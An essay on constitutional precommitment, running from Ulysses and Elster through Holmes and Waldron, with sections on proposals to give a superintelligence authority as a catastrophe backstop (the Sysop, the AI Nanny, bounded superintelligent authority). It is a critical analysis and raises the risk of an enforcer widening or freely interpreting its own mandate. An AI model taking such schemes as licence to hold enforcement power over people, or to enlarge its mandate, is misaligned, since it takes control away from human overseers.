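# Constitutional Precommitment and a Superintelligent Backstop: Can Self-Binding Enlarge Self-Government?

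## Precommitment and the idea of a superintelligent backstop

Precommitment is an act by which a person or group makes one of their own later choices impossible, harder or less attractive. Someone who gives a friend the car keys before the first drink precommits. Political theorists have long read constitutions as a people's decision, in a calm moment, to make certain later choices harder for itself. A newer and so far hypothetical proposal extends this idea to artificial intelligence. A people would authorize a superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than any person or human institution across nearly all fields, to serve as a backstop, meaning that it would leave ordinary decisions alone and act only to stop an irreversible catastrophe.

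Any such limit seems to reduce collective self-government, in which citizens, as equals, make their common decisions and control those who act for them. Stephen Holmes, in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1995), argued that constitutional limits can make democracy possible instead of merely restricting it. Whether a limit backed by a superintelligence could do the same depends on how precommitment works, which the literature nearly always explains with the story of Ulysses and the Sirens.

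### Ulysses at the mast

In Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus (Ulysses to the Romans and to most modern theorists) has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws every listener to death. In the translation carried by the digital library Perseids, the goddess Circe tells him beforehand to stop his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have the men tie him upright to the mast. He does both. When the song starts, he wants to be free and orders the crew with nods and frowns to untie him. They row on, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, add more rope. The men take out the wax and let him go only after the song has died away behind the ship.

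Every precommitment has the same four parts as that of Ulysses: a person who binds himself (Ulysses, while he can still think), a choice he fears he will make (going to the singers), a bond (the rope), and an enforcer who makes the bond hold (the crew). The enforcer is easy to overlook, but the rope would have been of little use without the crew, since a captain can order a sailor to cut a rope. It held because the men could not hear the song and obeyed his first order over his second, and they also knew when to stop enforcing it.

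Ulysses could have put wax in his own ears as well and been just as safe, but he would have heard nothing. The Sirens promise knowledge of all that happened at Troy and of everything that happens on earth, and the Dickinson College Commentaries, an annotated edition of classical texts, describe Circe's advice as a way of experiencing their power without penalty. The rope let him listen safely by keeping him from going to them. A limit that lets people do more than they could without it is an enabling constraint.

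The social theorist Jon Elster turned the story into a theory in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), which examines what people who know their will is weak can still rationally do. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025), a philosophy dissertation on constitutional precommitment, goes through Elster's five conditions for binding oneself. First, one must carry out a decision at one time, t1, in order to make it likelier that one will carry out another decision at a later time, t2. Because the purpose matters, a smoker who stops buying cigarettes has precommitted, but one who forgets the packet at home has not. Second, the act at t1 must remove at least one option that would otherwise have been open at t2, though it may also add new ones. Third, the act must set off a causal process in the outside world. A firm resolution is not enough, because a person with a weak will can hardly rely on it. Fourth,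 binding oneself at t1 must meet less inner resistance than doing the right thing unaided at t2 would have met. Fifth, binding oneself must be something one does rather than something one fails to do.

Some of the bonds Elster describes make an act impossible, while others only make it less attractive. A smoker who wants to quit can go for a long walk in the mountains, where there are no cigarettes, or can tell friends about the plan. Telling friends leaves smoking possible but removes the option of smoking without sarcastic comments. Elster thought such penalties usually mattered more than physical impossibility, which is often unfeasible or demands too large a sacrifice. This matters for politics because laws seldom make anything physically impossible.

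### From the ship to the constitution

The comparison between the ship and the state is about three centuries older than Elster's book. Spinoza used it in *Political Treatise*, left unfinished at his death in 1677, to explain how a king can be subject to law without ceasing to be king. He argued that ministers who refuse an order that conflicts with the fundamental principles of the state are still obeying the king, just as Ulysses' crew obeyed him by refusing to untie him. Because kings can be tempted like other men, a stable monarchy needs an arrangement in which all law is the king's declared will but not everything the king wills is law. Rothwell collects later versions, including the American senator John Potter Stockton's description of constitutions as "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments" and the economist Friedrich Hayek's image of Peter sober binding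 Peter drunk.

Elster himself discussed politics only briefly, in about a paragraph. A direct democracy, in which citizens vote on every issue or can recall their representatives at any moment, would tend to keep changing course and reopening its own plans. Periodic elections could therefore count as the electorate's way of protecting itself against its own impulsiveness. Elster also took up the economist Assar Lindbeck's suggestion that holding elections at random intervals would stop politicians from packing unpopular measures into the start of a term and popular ones into the end. He discussed one difficulty as the paradox of democracy, in which each generation wants to be free to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors. In 2000 he withdrew the comparison between elections and self-binding, partly because a society, unlike a person, has almost nothing outside itself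 that it could entrust with enforcing its commitments.

In an actual state, a constitution can play the part of the rope and crew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* entry defines a constitution, in the minimal sense, as a set of norms that create and structure the power of government and perhaps define its limits. Every state has a constitution in this sense, even that of Rex, an imaginary monarch whose constitution is a single rule granting him unlimited power. Constitutionalism also requires that the norms significantly limit what government may do. Regina, another imaginary monarch, has all of Rex's powers except the power to legislate on religion, so her state has the beginnings of constitutionalism.

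If Regina could drop the restriction whenever she liked, it would be hard to say that it restricted her. This is the reason for entrenchment, which makes constitutional norms harder to change for the people whose power they limit. Most written constitutions allow amendment but require more than an ordinary vote, such as a supermajority, a referendum or the consent of a certain number of provinces. Regina, for example, might need the agreement of two thirds of her subjects to remove the restriction.

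She might also cheat by ordering all shops to close on Sundays and claiming that the aim is rest, not worship. Under judicial review, a court independent of her decides whether that counts as legislating on religion, and it can set her decree aside. The United States adopted judicial review in *Marbury v. Madison*, and most nations have followed. In New Zealand, however, courts may not strike down legislation for exceeding constitutional limits, and Parliament polices itself, on the whole responsibly according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The rationale for judicial review, according to Marmor (2007), is that together with a written constitution it shields certain moral and political decisions from majority rule. It also gives the reviewer a good deal of power. In 1717 Bishop Hoadly told the English king that whoever has the final authority to interpret a law is the real lawgiver,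 and this applies to any enforcer that interprets its own instructions.

A constitution, then, has all four parts of a precommitment. A people fears that it will, say, jail its critics in a panic, so it binds itself with an entrenched clause that a court enforces. But unlike Ulysses's crew, who could not hear the song, judges are exposed to the temptations they are supposed to resist, because they belong to the same society. A government with soldiers can also ignore them. A constitution therefore works like Elster's sarcastic friends, by deterring the feared choice rather than preventing it. The proposals for a superintelligent enforcer would make that choice nearly impossible, and would have something outside the society enforce the constraint.

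### The Sysop, the Nanny and bounded authority

Nobody has built a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early book-length treatment of how to make an advanced AI benevolent, defined it as ability far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky distinguished a weak form, which thinks as humans do but vastly faster, from a strong form, which surpasses humans much as humans surpass chimpanzees or dogs.

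The same work contains an early and far more sweeping version of the backstop. The "Sysop" (short for system operator) is a superintelligence that serves as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Yudkowsky called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". He argued for it by imagining a future of many independent communities, each running on its own superintelligence with its own idea of the good, and considering what would happen if attack were stronger than defence and if it were weaker.

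If attack is stronger, a single aggressor can ruin everyone who lacks a protector. Most superintelligences may be benign, but if people keep creating them, one will eventually be an aggressor. To give an example that is not in the original, if each new system has an independent chance p of being an aggressor, the chance that n systems include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent and a hundred systems, that is about 37 percent, and it keeps falling as n grows. If defence is stronger, the aggressor problem goes away, but a worse one replaces it, because a ruling class can torture trillions of victims behind walls that nobody can breach. Yudkowsky called this the "hell polis". A single underlying system would prevent both problems.

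Yudkowsky insisted that such power need not be intrusive. A person who disliked interference could do anything with the matter he owned, and would notice the Sysop only if he tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, when he would get an "illegal operation" error. The Sysop is a very clear example of a limit that people notice only when they attempt something forbidden, but it falls short as a precommitment because nobody in the scenario binds himself. The benevolent superintelligence works out from its moral premises and the facts whether a Sysop would be a good idea, and Yudkowsky was explicit that even its programmers do not get to decide. The rules are also broad, covering all coercion, everyone's share of the Solar System's resources, and even a suffering program on a home computer.

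The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a more modest and more political proposal. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) suggested building a system to keep the planet under control while people work out how to bring about a good "Singularity", the transition that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. The "AI Nanny" would be only somewhat smarter than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. Goertzel considered this gap mild, but it is about the same as the one Yudkowsky called strong. The system would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a massive contingent of robots. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, prevent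 technologies that threatened its ability to do its job, and listen to thoughtful people who suspected that it had misread its goals. Within 200 years, it would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI.

The case for a Nanny rests on five premises: (1) nobody can halt the advance of technology; (2) this advance lets smaller and smaller groups do greater and greater damage; (3) people are becoming less able to monitor it; (4) a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably launch a good Singularity; and (5) a permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable. Only the last is a value judgment. The fourth drew the sharpest technical reply, from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. According to the Alignment Forum's summary, they held that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully benevolent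 AI, in which case a Nanny would not be much easier to build.

The time limit brings Goertzel's AI Nanny closest to Ulysses, whose crew untied him once they had passed the island, but the fit is loose. Goertzel called the figure of 200 years somewhat arbitrary, and thought that people might simply relaunch the Nanny if they were not ready when it ran out. A follow-up article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allowed that the delay might be eternal. The proposal also has no provision for early release. To the worry that someone might notice a fatal flaw just after the start, when it was too late to fix, Goertzel answered only "Oops." Not everyone would necessarily be asked, since Goertzel found it conceivable that a single party could install the Nanny without anybody else's permission. The goals are also a problem, because a system that must end scarcity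 and suppress whatever might get in the way has a mandate (the list of matters on which an enforcer may act, and the means it may use) with almost no limits.

The most careful statement of a narrower idea appears in Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which defines "bounded superintelligent authority" by five conditions without claiming that it would be feasible or desirable. First, an artificial system whose abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution, across a broad range of matters relevant to governing, holds a defined role within several levels of government. Second, a constitution limits its authority to a specified domain, such as resolving coordination failures, monitoring existential risks or verifying compliance with treaties. Third, national, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything the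 constitution does not explicitly delegate. Fourth, human institutions have constitutional means to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role. Fifth, the arrangement must be reauthorized at regular intervals.

Rost's specification excludes world government, unrestricted authority and the replacement of democracy. It also specifies that a people does the binding and can undo it, which the earlier schemes left out or left vague. It is unclear whether the exclusions could hold against an enforcer so much more capable than its overseers. Rost tests the scheme against six standards of good government and finds structural failures on four.

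### Adviser, ruler, halt

A backstop is easy to confuse with three other things that people propose to do about advanced AI.

An adviser makes recommendations and leaves the decision to someone else. Rost gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult it in sentencing, with mandatory warnings about its limitations, but in effect did not let it determine the sentence. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better is enough to give someone the right to command. If a superintelligent adviser warned a government that a laboratory was about to release a plague, the government could ignore the warning, whereas a backstop would stop the release. Expertise alone cannot give a backstop the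 authority to do this, so it matters a great deal who grants that authority.

Unlike a backstop, a ruler decides ordinary matters such as hospital policy. The AI Nanny is close to being a ruler because it has duties toward medicine and the economy. A backstop would also become a ruler, whatever its title, if it could expand its own mandate or interpret it so freely that the effect was the same.

A temporary halt to AI development is a different kind of precommitment, in which people agree not to build superintelligence for a time. Rost reports that the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026 and that over 133,000 people have signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, calling for international action against uncontrolled development. But a halt doesn't reduce other dangers, such as nuclear weapons, and it needs its own enforcer.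 Goertzel doubted that one could be found among existing states. If the United States stopped, he wrote, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than an example to follow. Rost treats prevention as compatible with preparing for its failure, and the idea of a backstop doesn't require anyone to hurry to build one.

### A federation and three acts

Suppose a world federation authorizes a superintelligence to block three acts: the release of a pathogen capable of causing human extinction, the start of a general nuclear war, and the deployment of a planetary technology whose effects nobody could reverse, such as self-replicating machines. It may do nothing else. The federation and its members keep control of taxes, schools, borders and elections, and they handle most disasters themselves. The superintelligence does not intervene if two members fight a long conventional war, or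 if a government handles an ordinary epidemic so badly that a million people die. The mandate is so narrow that a guardian that cared about welfare in general would find this inaction very hard to justify.

The federation binds itself and its members, the three acts are the feared choices, and the bond is a charter and the physical means of enforcing it. The three acts are not equally clear. Observers can recognize a missile launch, but calling a technology irreversible is a prediction, possibly one that only the enforcer can check. Bishop Hoadly would have focused on the third act. The case leaves open how the federation could amend or withdraw the mandate, because much of the disagreement about backstops is over that question.

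The final assumption is that the superintelligence is built to keep to its mandate and does so. This is a very large assumption, because alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the ends its makers intend, is unsolved for systems of this power. But without it there is little to discuss, since an enforcer with aims of its own would be plainly dangerous. Rost makes a similar assumption, that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and argues that the problems of governing it persist even then. A reliable enforcer can still be impossible to resist, and its reasons impossible to follow, so citizens may wonder whether they govern themselves under it, however well it behaves.

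That question has three parts. Do constraints ever enable a people to govern itself, or is that only a flattering way to describe being restricted? If some do, is a backstop one of them, or is it only a safety device, like a sea wall, with no particular bearing on democracy? And if a backstop can enable self-government, does the enforcer's superiority undermine that? The last question arises because Ulysses was bound by his own crew, who were no wiser than he was and ordinarily took his orders.

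## Holmes's argument that constitutional limits make democracy possible

The American political theorist Holmes first published his essay in 1988 and reprinted it in his 1995 book *Passions and Constraint*. It begins with a claim by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century philosopher of popular sovereignty, that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. On this view, if the people are sovereign, the law is whatever they will now, and a decision they made last year has authority only while they still agree with it. Promises to oneself have the same problem. Someone who promises a friend that he will stop smoking needs the friend's permission to get out of the promise, but if he promises only himself, he can give himself permission.

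A constitution seems harder to justify than a promise to oneself, because most of the people who live under it never agreed to it. Holmes asks how government can rest on the consent of the governed when a founding convention pre-empted their later consent, and why a minority of citizens should be able to prevent an amendment. In the United States, thirteen of the fifty states can block one. In the 1995 version, quoted in *Constitutional Liberty versus Self-Government?* (2016), he asks whether limited government is "the antonym of self-government".

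Holmes rejects "negative constitutionalism", his name for the view that a constitution exists mainly or only to protect individuals by restraining the government. He defends a "positive constitutionalism" in which the same limits also make democracy possible. Richard St. John's review of *Passions and Constraint* sums up the book with a sentence from it, that constitutionalism and democracy present "a paradox, not a contradiction". To show this, Holmes turns to a quarrel among the American founders.

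### Jefferson, Paine and Madison on rule by the dead

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that nobody on either side of the Atlantic seemed to have asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it had no such right. He took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living" (usufruct is the right to use and profit from a thing without owning it), and that the dead have neither powers nor rights over it. A man's land stops being his when he dies, and Jefferson reasoned the same way about a generation's debts and laws. He put the length of a generation at nineteen years, which by the mortality tables of the time was roughly how long it took for half of the adults alive at any moment to die. As a Coursera course on Jefferson recounts, he proposed that no debt should last longer than nineteen years, and that Americans should rewrite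 all their laws, even their constitutions, that often.

Jefferson held to this for the rest of his life. In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, he wrote that only persons can have rights, and that the dead are not even things, since the matter of their bodies now forms part of other animals, vegetables and minerals. But he conceded in the same letter that a generation "may bind itself" for as long as its majority is alive, which Rousseau's sentence would rule out. He also wrote that "the inherent and unalienable rights of man" stay unchangeable however many majorities come and go. Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, likewise attacked rule by the dead without thinking that the living could do whatever they liked. As the Brazilian philosopher Cristina Foroni Consani summarizes his view in *A crítica de Jeremy Waldron ao constitucionalismo contemporâneo* (2014), rights belong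 to all generations equally and none may monopolize them.

Madison answered that the living inherit more than bare earth. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes him granting them a title to the earth "in its natural State only". He argued that those who benefit from the improvements made by the dead take on an obligation, which they can meet only by carrying out the will of the dead that came with those improvements. The legal scholar Ilan Wurman counts the Constitution itself among the improvements.

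This argument about debt is not very strong. Nobody asks the heirs whether they want the improvement, and a debt they can discharge only by obedience is an odd one. The argument also covers only the parts of a constitution that are improvements. Holmes keeps Madison's idea of a useful inheritance but puts much less emphasis on the debt. In Consani's account, Holmes describes constitution-making as a division of labour between generations. A parliament elected in May can pass a budget in June because the founders already settled how many chambers it has, who presides over them and what counts as a majority. Rothwell cites an ancient joke about people who keep redoing this work, in which an Athenian who went away for three months would not recognize the city on his return because of all the new laws.

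Holmes also doubted that any generation had ever started afresh in the way Jefferson imagined, owing nothing to its predecessors. The framers of the American constitution drew on Harrington, Locke and Montesquieu, on English political practice and on the existing state constitutions. Later generations could amend the result. Holmes thought that Jefferson and Paine missed this because they were too certain of progress.

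But Jefferson could reply that his scheme lets the living keep a good constitution by reviewing and readopting it every nineteen years. They would lose some time and security. That loss may be heavy, but it is a matter of convenience, which does not show that the dead have any authority. Holmes needed a stronger claim, that without some inherited rules the living could not decide anything at all.

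### Rules that give a people a will

Suppose a hundred villagers have to choose a site for a bridge. Forty prefer the north, then the middle, then the south. Thirty-five prefer the south, then the middle, then the north. The other twenty-five prefer the middle, then the south, then the north. If the site with the most first choices wins, the bridge goes in the north, with 40 votes. If the two leading sites go to a run-off, the twenty-five switch to the south, which beats the north by 60 to 40. If the villagers compare the sites in pairs, the middle beats the north by 60 to 40 and the south by 65 to 35. Three reasonable rules therefore lead to three different sites, even though the villagers' preferences are the same each time.

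The example shows why Holmes thought Rousseau had started from the wrong picture, though it is not Holmes's own. Rousseau assumed that the will exists before the chains. That is usually true of a single person, but it is hard to say what a population's will is until there is a rule for working it out. Holmes put this most sharply in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, a 2012 handbook chapter, where he called majority rule a rule "presupposed by, not produced by, collective choice". The people cannot adopt it by voting, because they would already need to know how to count the vote and who is a member and may take part.

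A people also has to keep its decision rule fixed long enough to use it. The philosopher János Kis (2009) sets out this step of Holmes's argument in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. If the procedure is always open to change, the losers can always say that another procedure would have given them a better decision. In the village, the northern party would insist on choosing the option with the most first choices, the southern party would insist on a run-off, and nobody would build a bridge. Kis stresses that this would happen even if every villager were entirely rational. The argument therefore doesn't need the older picture of Peter sober tying up Peter drunk, as Holmes said. Even a lucid and virtuous generation would benefit from a settled way to resolve its conflicts.

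Holmes described such rules using a distinction from the philosophy of language. A regulative rule, such as "no smoking", governs something people were already doing, while a constitutive rule, such as "bishops move diagonally", makes a new practice possible. Holmes also compared constitutional rules with the rules of grammar. English speakers cannot put words in just any order, but it would be strange to call this a loss of free speech, since without grammar they could say very little. *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy* (Consani, 2015) quotes Holmes as saying that democracy is always the rule of the people "within certain predetermined channels". He thought that a people that refused to bind itself would be unable to act collectively at all.

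This argument weakens the analogy with Ulysses. In the 2012 chapter, Holmes wrote that the analogy fails because Ulysses was already a captain when he gave the order. He could make up his mind, and he had a crew that would obey him. Hundreds of thousands of farmers spread along the Atlantic coast had no way to decide together and no one to carry out their decision. At the founding of a state, then, there is not yet a people that can bind itself, because the binding creates it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron goes further, concluding that settling a procedure is not precommitment at all.

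A constitutive rule works only if people follow it, which the comparison with chess can obscure. *Can Constitutive Rules Create a Practice?* argues that such rules make new forms of behaviour possible but cannot create a practice by themselves. One can print a rulebook for a game that nobody ever plays, and many countries have had electoral laws of that sort. The rule turns a population into a people able to decide only where the losers accept the count and defeated officials leave office. Holmes's favourite comparison, which he took from Machiavelli, has the same gap. In *Can Constitutions Think?*, an essay from the years of George W. Bush's presidency, Holmes describes military drill as a primitive constitution that turns a shapeless rabble into a fighting machine and so creates power where there was none, but drill can do this only if people turn up for it.

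Holmes's argument shows that a people needs some settled rule, but not which reasonable rule to prefer or that the rule must be hard to change. The villagers need to know how they will count the votes this year, and a habit is enough for that. Britain has no real equivalent of American federalism or judicial review, yet Holmes himself observes that it protects the basic liberties just as well. Someone who wants to require a two-thirds majority for amendments, or to let a court strike down laws, needs a further argument.

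Holmes also wanted to include the rights that make public debate possible, such as the right to criticize the government. Here he followed the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who held that such restrictions reinforce democracy. The later essay argues that powerful people hate to admit their own mistakes but are delighted to point out those of others, so a sensible constitution separates the power to correct mistakes from the power to make them, and protects the people who do the correcting. Holmes compares this to the double-blind test, which restricts what a scientist may claim to know and makes science better at finding things out. This is a good argument, but it shows that free speech helps a majority decide well, not that a majority needs it to decide at all, the way speakers need grammar to talk. The villagers could still choose their site by majority vote if nobody dared to criticize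 the headman, though they would probably choose worse.

### Rules that keep a later choice open

Holmes's example of a limit that preserves choice is a constitutional ban on slavery. He wrote that generation A can use a constitution to help generation C protect itself from being sold into slavery by generation B. To B, the ban is rule by the dead, since A has taken away something B might have wanted to do, but for C it keeps people free to make their own decisions.

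This turns around Jefferson's principle that the dead should not govern the living, since today's living will be dead when later generations live under their decisions. If nothing restrains B, it can govern C far more harshly than A governed B, and C is not yet there to object. Anyone who wants each generation to be free when its turn comes has to accept some limit on every generation, including the present one. Jefferson came close to saying so when he exempted unalienable rights from change. His nineteen-year rule is also such a limit, because it forbids any generation to make its constitution permanent.

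The same reasoning explains why Holmes thought that a people may not vote itself into bondage. Selling oneself into slavery is a voluntary act that ends all later voluntary acts, so keeping the will free requires some restriction on what it may do. He found everyday versions of this in what he called autopaternalism, in which people treat themselves as a sensible parent might. Someone who puts the alarm clock across the room can't switch it off from bed, but is more likely to get to work on time. A minimum-wage law stops workers from agreeing to less, and may give them a better chance of getting what they want. Holmes wrote, in a sentence Consani quotes, that "collective self-binding can be an instrument of collective self-rule".

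Holmes acknowledged limits to the comparison with alarm clocks. The sleeper gives up an ability he had before, whereas a constitution also sets up debates and deadlines that improve people's later choices. A dieter who keeps no chocolate in the house is making up for a lack of willpower, and might in principle train himself to do without the trick. But Holmes thought a whole society would do better to rely on checks and balances, because unshakeable civic virtue in everyone would burden people's consciences and make them all alike. An alarm clock also has a single purpose, while a constitution has to serve purposes that its makers could not have known.

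A limit must meet three conditions to preserve choice in this way. First, it must forbid something that is hard to undo, since C can reverse anything else itself. If B taxes salt, C can repeal the tax, so A has no justification for interfering. Second, the limit must leave C with more choices than it removes. Third, A must be able to identify the danger in advance without guessing what C will want. The ban on slavery meets this third condition very well, because A needs to know only that the people of C will want to make their own decisions.

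But an entrenched clause can have the same form and do the opposite. Until 1808, Article V of the American constitution forbade any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. There too, an earlier generation bound a later one, but the clause protected a trade in people who had no say in the matter. Whether a limit preserves choice therefore depends on what it leaves people able to do, and on which people.

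Irreversibility is not a sufficient test either. Every generation closes off some of its successors' options simply by living. It builds a city where there was a forest, or leaves the forest and so never has the city, and it lets some languages die out while others spread. If the argument condemned every irreversible act, it would leave B with nothing to decide, though B also has a claim to govern itself. Holmes's case is convincing because slavery takes away the ability to choose in general. It weakens as the loss becomes more specific, and it has little force for an ordinary loss, such as a fine view or a profitable industry. A backstop against human extinction would be close to the slavery case, since a generation that does not exist has no options.

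### Promises that others can believe

A limit can also change what other people are willing to do. Holmes developed this idea from the French jurist Jean Bodin, who published his *Six Books of the Republic* in 1576, during France's wars of religion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bodin was convinced that only a prince with absolute and indivisible power could bring peace. Holmes noticed that Bodin nonetheless kept advising the king to restrict himself. The king should not try to save souls or punish heretics, Bodin argued, because the attempt would only provoke rebellion. In Holmes's reading, which St. John summarizes, Bodin turned the old commands of natural law into conditions for ruling successfully, so even a king without moral scruples should restrict himself because doing so will make him stronger.

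One of Bodin's examples shows how a limit on the king can work through trust. The king had trouble finding out what his agents in the provinces were doing in his name, and sending more officials to watch them would not have helped much. But members of the Estates General, the assembly of the realm, could complain about any of the king's agents without fear of punishment. As Holmes retells it, this immunity made the assembly a source of information for the king, who gave up the power to punish his critics and learned the truth about his officials in return. The bargain works only if the critics believe him, because a deputy who thinks the king might change his mind will keep quiet.

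The 2012 chapter applies the same logic to public debt. A government that can refuse to repay its loans has one more option than a government that cannot, but lenders charge it more interest. To illustrate with figures that are not from Holmes, suppose lenders could earn 4 percent elsewhere without risk, and they see a one in ten chance that the government will repay nothing. To do as well on average, they need an interest rate r at which 0.9 × (1 + r) = 1.04, or about 15.6 percent. If a credible limit reduces the chance of default to one in a hundred, they need only about 5.1 percent. On a one-year loan of a million, giving up the freedom to default saves the government about 105,000. In Holmes's use of the Ulysses story, a government that binds itself to repay is partly resisting the Sirens' songs of tax relief and paper money, but it is also making "a bid to become a Siren" and lure money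 out of lenders' pockets.

Jefferson's plan would have made this difficult. Under a constitution that lapsed every nineteen years, a ten-year loan made in the fifteenth year would outlast the constitution that secured it, so a prudent lender would charge more interest. Jefferson might not have minded, since he wanted to stop one generation from spending the next one's money.

Limits that create trust work only when the ruler needs cooperation from someone who is free to refuse, such as a lender or a witness. That person must believe the limit will hold, so breaking it must be either impossible or harmful to the ruler. The ruler must also gain more from the cooperation than he loses by being unable to cheat. The need for belief is a problem for Holmes's reading of Bodin, because if the king limits himself only while it benefits him, others will trust him only for that long. The political scientists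 Tessarolo and Arum argue that Bodin placed his sovereigns under a universal legal order with binding and enforceable constraints. If they are right, Bodin's king was less free to change his mind than Holmes suggests, so lenders had more reason to trust him.

The Mises Review made a more general objection to the word "stronger", arguing that Holmes never says what common goal a limited monarchy achieves more efficiently than an unlimited one. The two will attempt different things, so each will do well at what it attempts. This is a fair point against the broad claim in *Passions and Constraint* that a liberal constitution can increase the capacity of the state. It has less force against the loan example, where a bound and an unbound government both want to borrow a million and the bound one can do so at lower cost.

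The main weakness of the borrowing argument is that cheap credit is useful to any ruler, and Bodin's examples are about a king. A king who keeps his word can raise an army more easily and may well use it against his subjects. Limits that create trust produce power, and whether that power adds to self-government depends on who controls it. Constitutive rules, by contrast, contribute to self-government directly, because a rule for counting everybody's vote already gives everybody a part in the decision. So the borrowing argument helps Holmes's case for democracy only after he has made that case on other grounds.

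### When an enabling rule takes sides

Everyone in the village gains from having a rule, but they don't all gain from the same one. The northern party wants to count first choices, and its opponents can see that this would put the bridge in the north. If the village's founders had lived in the north, they would have had a good reason to choose that rule. They would also have had a strong public argument for it, that a village without a rule cannot decide anything, which is true but is no reason to put the bridge in the north.

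Holmes knew that real constitutions come about in something like this way. A scattered population cannot write one, but a small elite can, and in his 2012 chapter he says that such elites can make, interpret and enforce rules that suit their interests. His example is the Contracts Clause of the American constitution, which bars states from passing laws that impair contracts. Creditors and their allies put it there to resist debtors and people behind on their taxes. The clause may have made America a better place to lend money, and so made credit cheaper for everyone, but it also let one group of citizens settle in advance its dispute with another. In the same chapter, Holmes finds that hardly anyone is consistent about when to restrain majorities. American liberals want firm restraints on majorities that are racist and none on majorities that want to redistribute wealth, and Holmes thinks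 conservatives are no more coherent.

He did not think this discredits constitutions. In the earlier essay he said that all laws serve the strong. Rules of royal succession stopped a king from choosing his own heir, and they lasted because they kept the leading families from killing one another whenever a king died. A rule that serves the powerful can also be good for nearly everyone else, or it can be good only for the powerful. The general argument that constitutional limits make democracy possible gives no way to tell the two cases apart.

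The constitutive argument depends on whether a clause entrenches a procedure or a policy. A rule that elections take place every four years settles how people will decide questions, while leaving almost all of those questions open. If the constitution requires a gold currency, it decides one of the questions itself, and people who disagree can change the answer only by amendment. The constitutive argument supports the election rule but not the gold rule. A defender of the gold rule would have to show that it keeps later choices open or creates valuable trust. Citizens may reasonably disagree about that economic question, so it would be odd to settle it for them in order to protect their ability to decide.

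The line between procedure and substance is not sharp. Holmes's companion essay of 1988, on what he called gag rules, defends taking some explosive subjects off the political agenda. A legislature that doesn't argue about religion can get on with matters on which its members might agree, and Holmes described this as self-control, not self-strangulation. A gag rule looks like a procedure, since it concerns only what members may discuss. But one of his examples is the 1836 rule by which the House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without debating them. The law was already on the slaveholders' side, so avoiding debate meant defeat for their opponents. When a procedure removes a subject from discussion, people who are content with the status quo get their way without having to defend it.

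It is similarly unclear which basic rights count as part of the democratic procedure. Most people will accept free speech and free association, because they are so closely tied to voting. Someone could then add schooling, because illiterate citizens can hardly follow a debate, and a minimum income, because hungry citizens have no time to follow one. Each step is plausible, but together they leave voters very little to decide. Consani sees a further problem, which is that the people who take part in forming the common will on questions of rights are mostly judges. This recalls Bishop Hoadly's warning about interpreters.

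Consani also argues that Holmes's theory makes results the test of a system, so he would have to call a monarchy democratic if it protected rights and looked after everyone's welfare. This objection fails against the constitutive argument, because a benevolent monarchy gives its subjects no procedure for deciding anything. It does apply to a defence of limits based only on the choices they preserve or the trust they create. A good king might secure both, and his subjects would have more options and cheaper loans without governing themselves. St. John's criticism is milder and, on the whole, fairer. He accepts much of what Holmes says about the usefulness of limits, but thinks Holmes weakened his case by refusing to admit any necessary tension between constitutionalism and democracy. The Contracts Clause shows this tension. It helped the government borrow but restricted what majorities could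 do about debt, and the benefit did not cancel the restriction for a debtor in 1790.

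## Whether a people can bind itself

Creditors and their allies imposed the Contracts Clause on the debtors of 1790, so it would be odd to call it self-restraint on the debtors' part. Holmes argued that limits can give a people a will, keep its later choices open and make others trust it. But limits can do all this and still be a way for some people to hold down others. If that is what constitutions are, the comparison with Ulysses is a mistake, and a charter for a superintelligent backstop would repeat it with a much more powerful enforcer.

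Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), and Elster did the most to make this case. Elster came to reject a comparison that he had helped to spread through his book.

### Disagreement and the sober self

According to *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review essay, Waldron holds that people have rights because they can think morally about other people's interests as well as their own, and that anyone who believes this should respect their views even when the views are wrong. But people who reason in good faith still disagree about what rights there are and what those rights require. Scientists who disagree mostly share a method for settling the matter, whereas every moral view comes with its own theory of what counts as a justification. Since a society has to act despite such disagreement, Waldron thinks it should give everyone an equal share in the decision.

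One of Waldron's objections concerns what counts as precommitment. When villagers agree to choose the site of a bridge by a run-off, they rule out no site, and whichever one wins is valid. When Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, he ruled out one particular act, going to the Sirens. Waldron calls the villagers' agreement a procedural pre-decision, and he thinks it has nothing to do with Ulysses's kind of self-binding.

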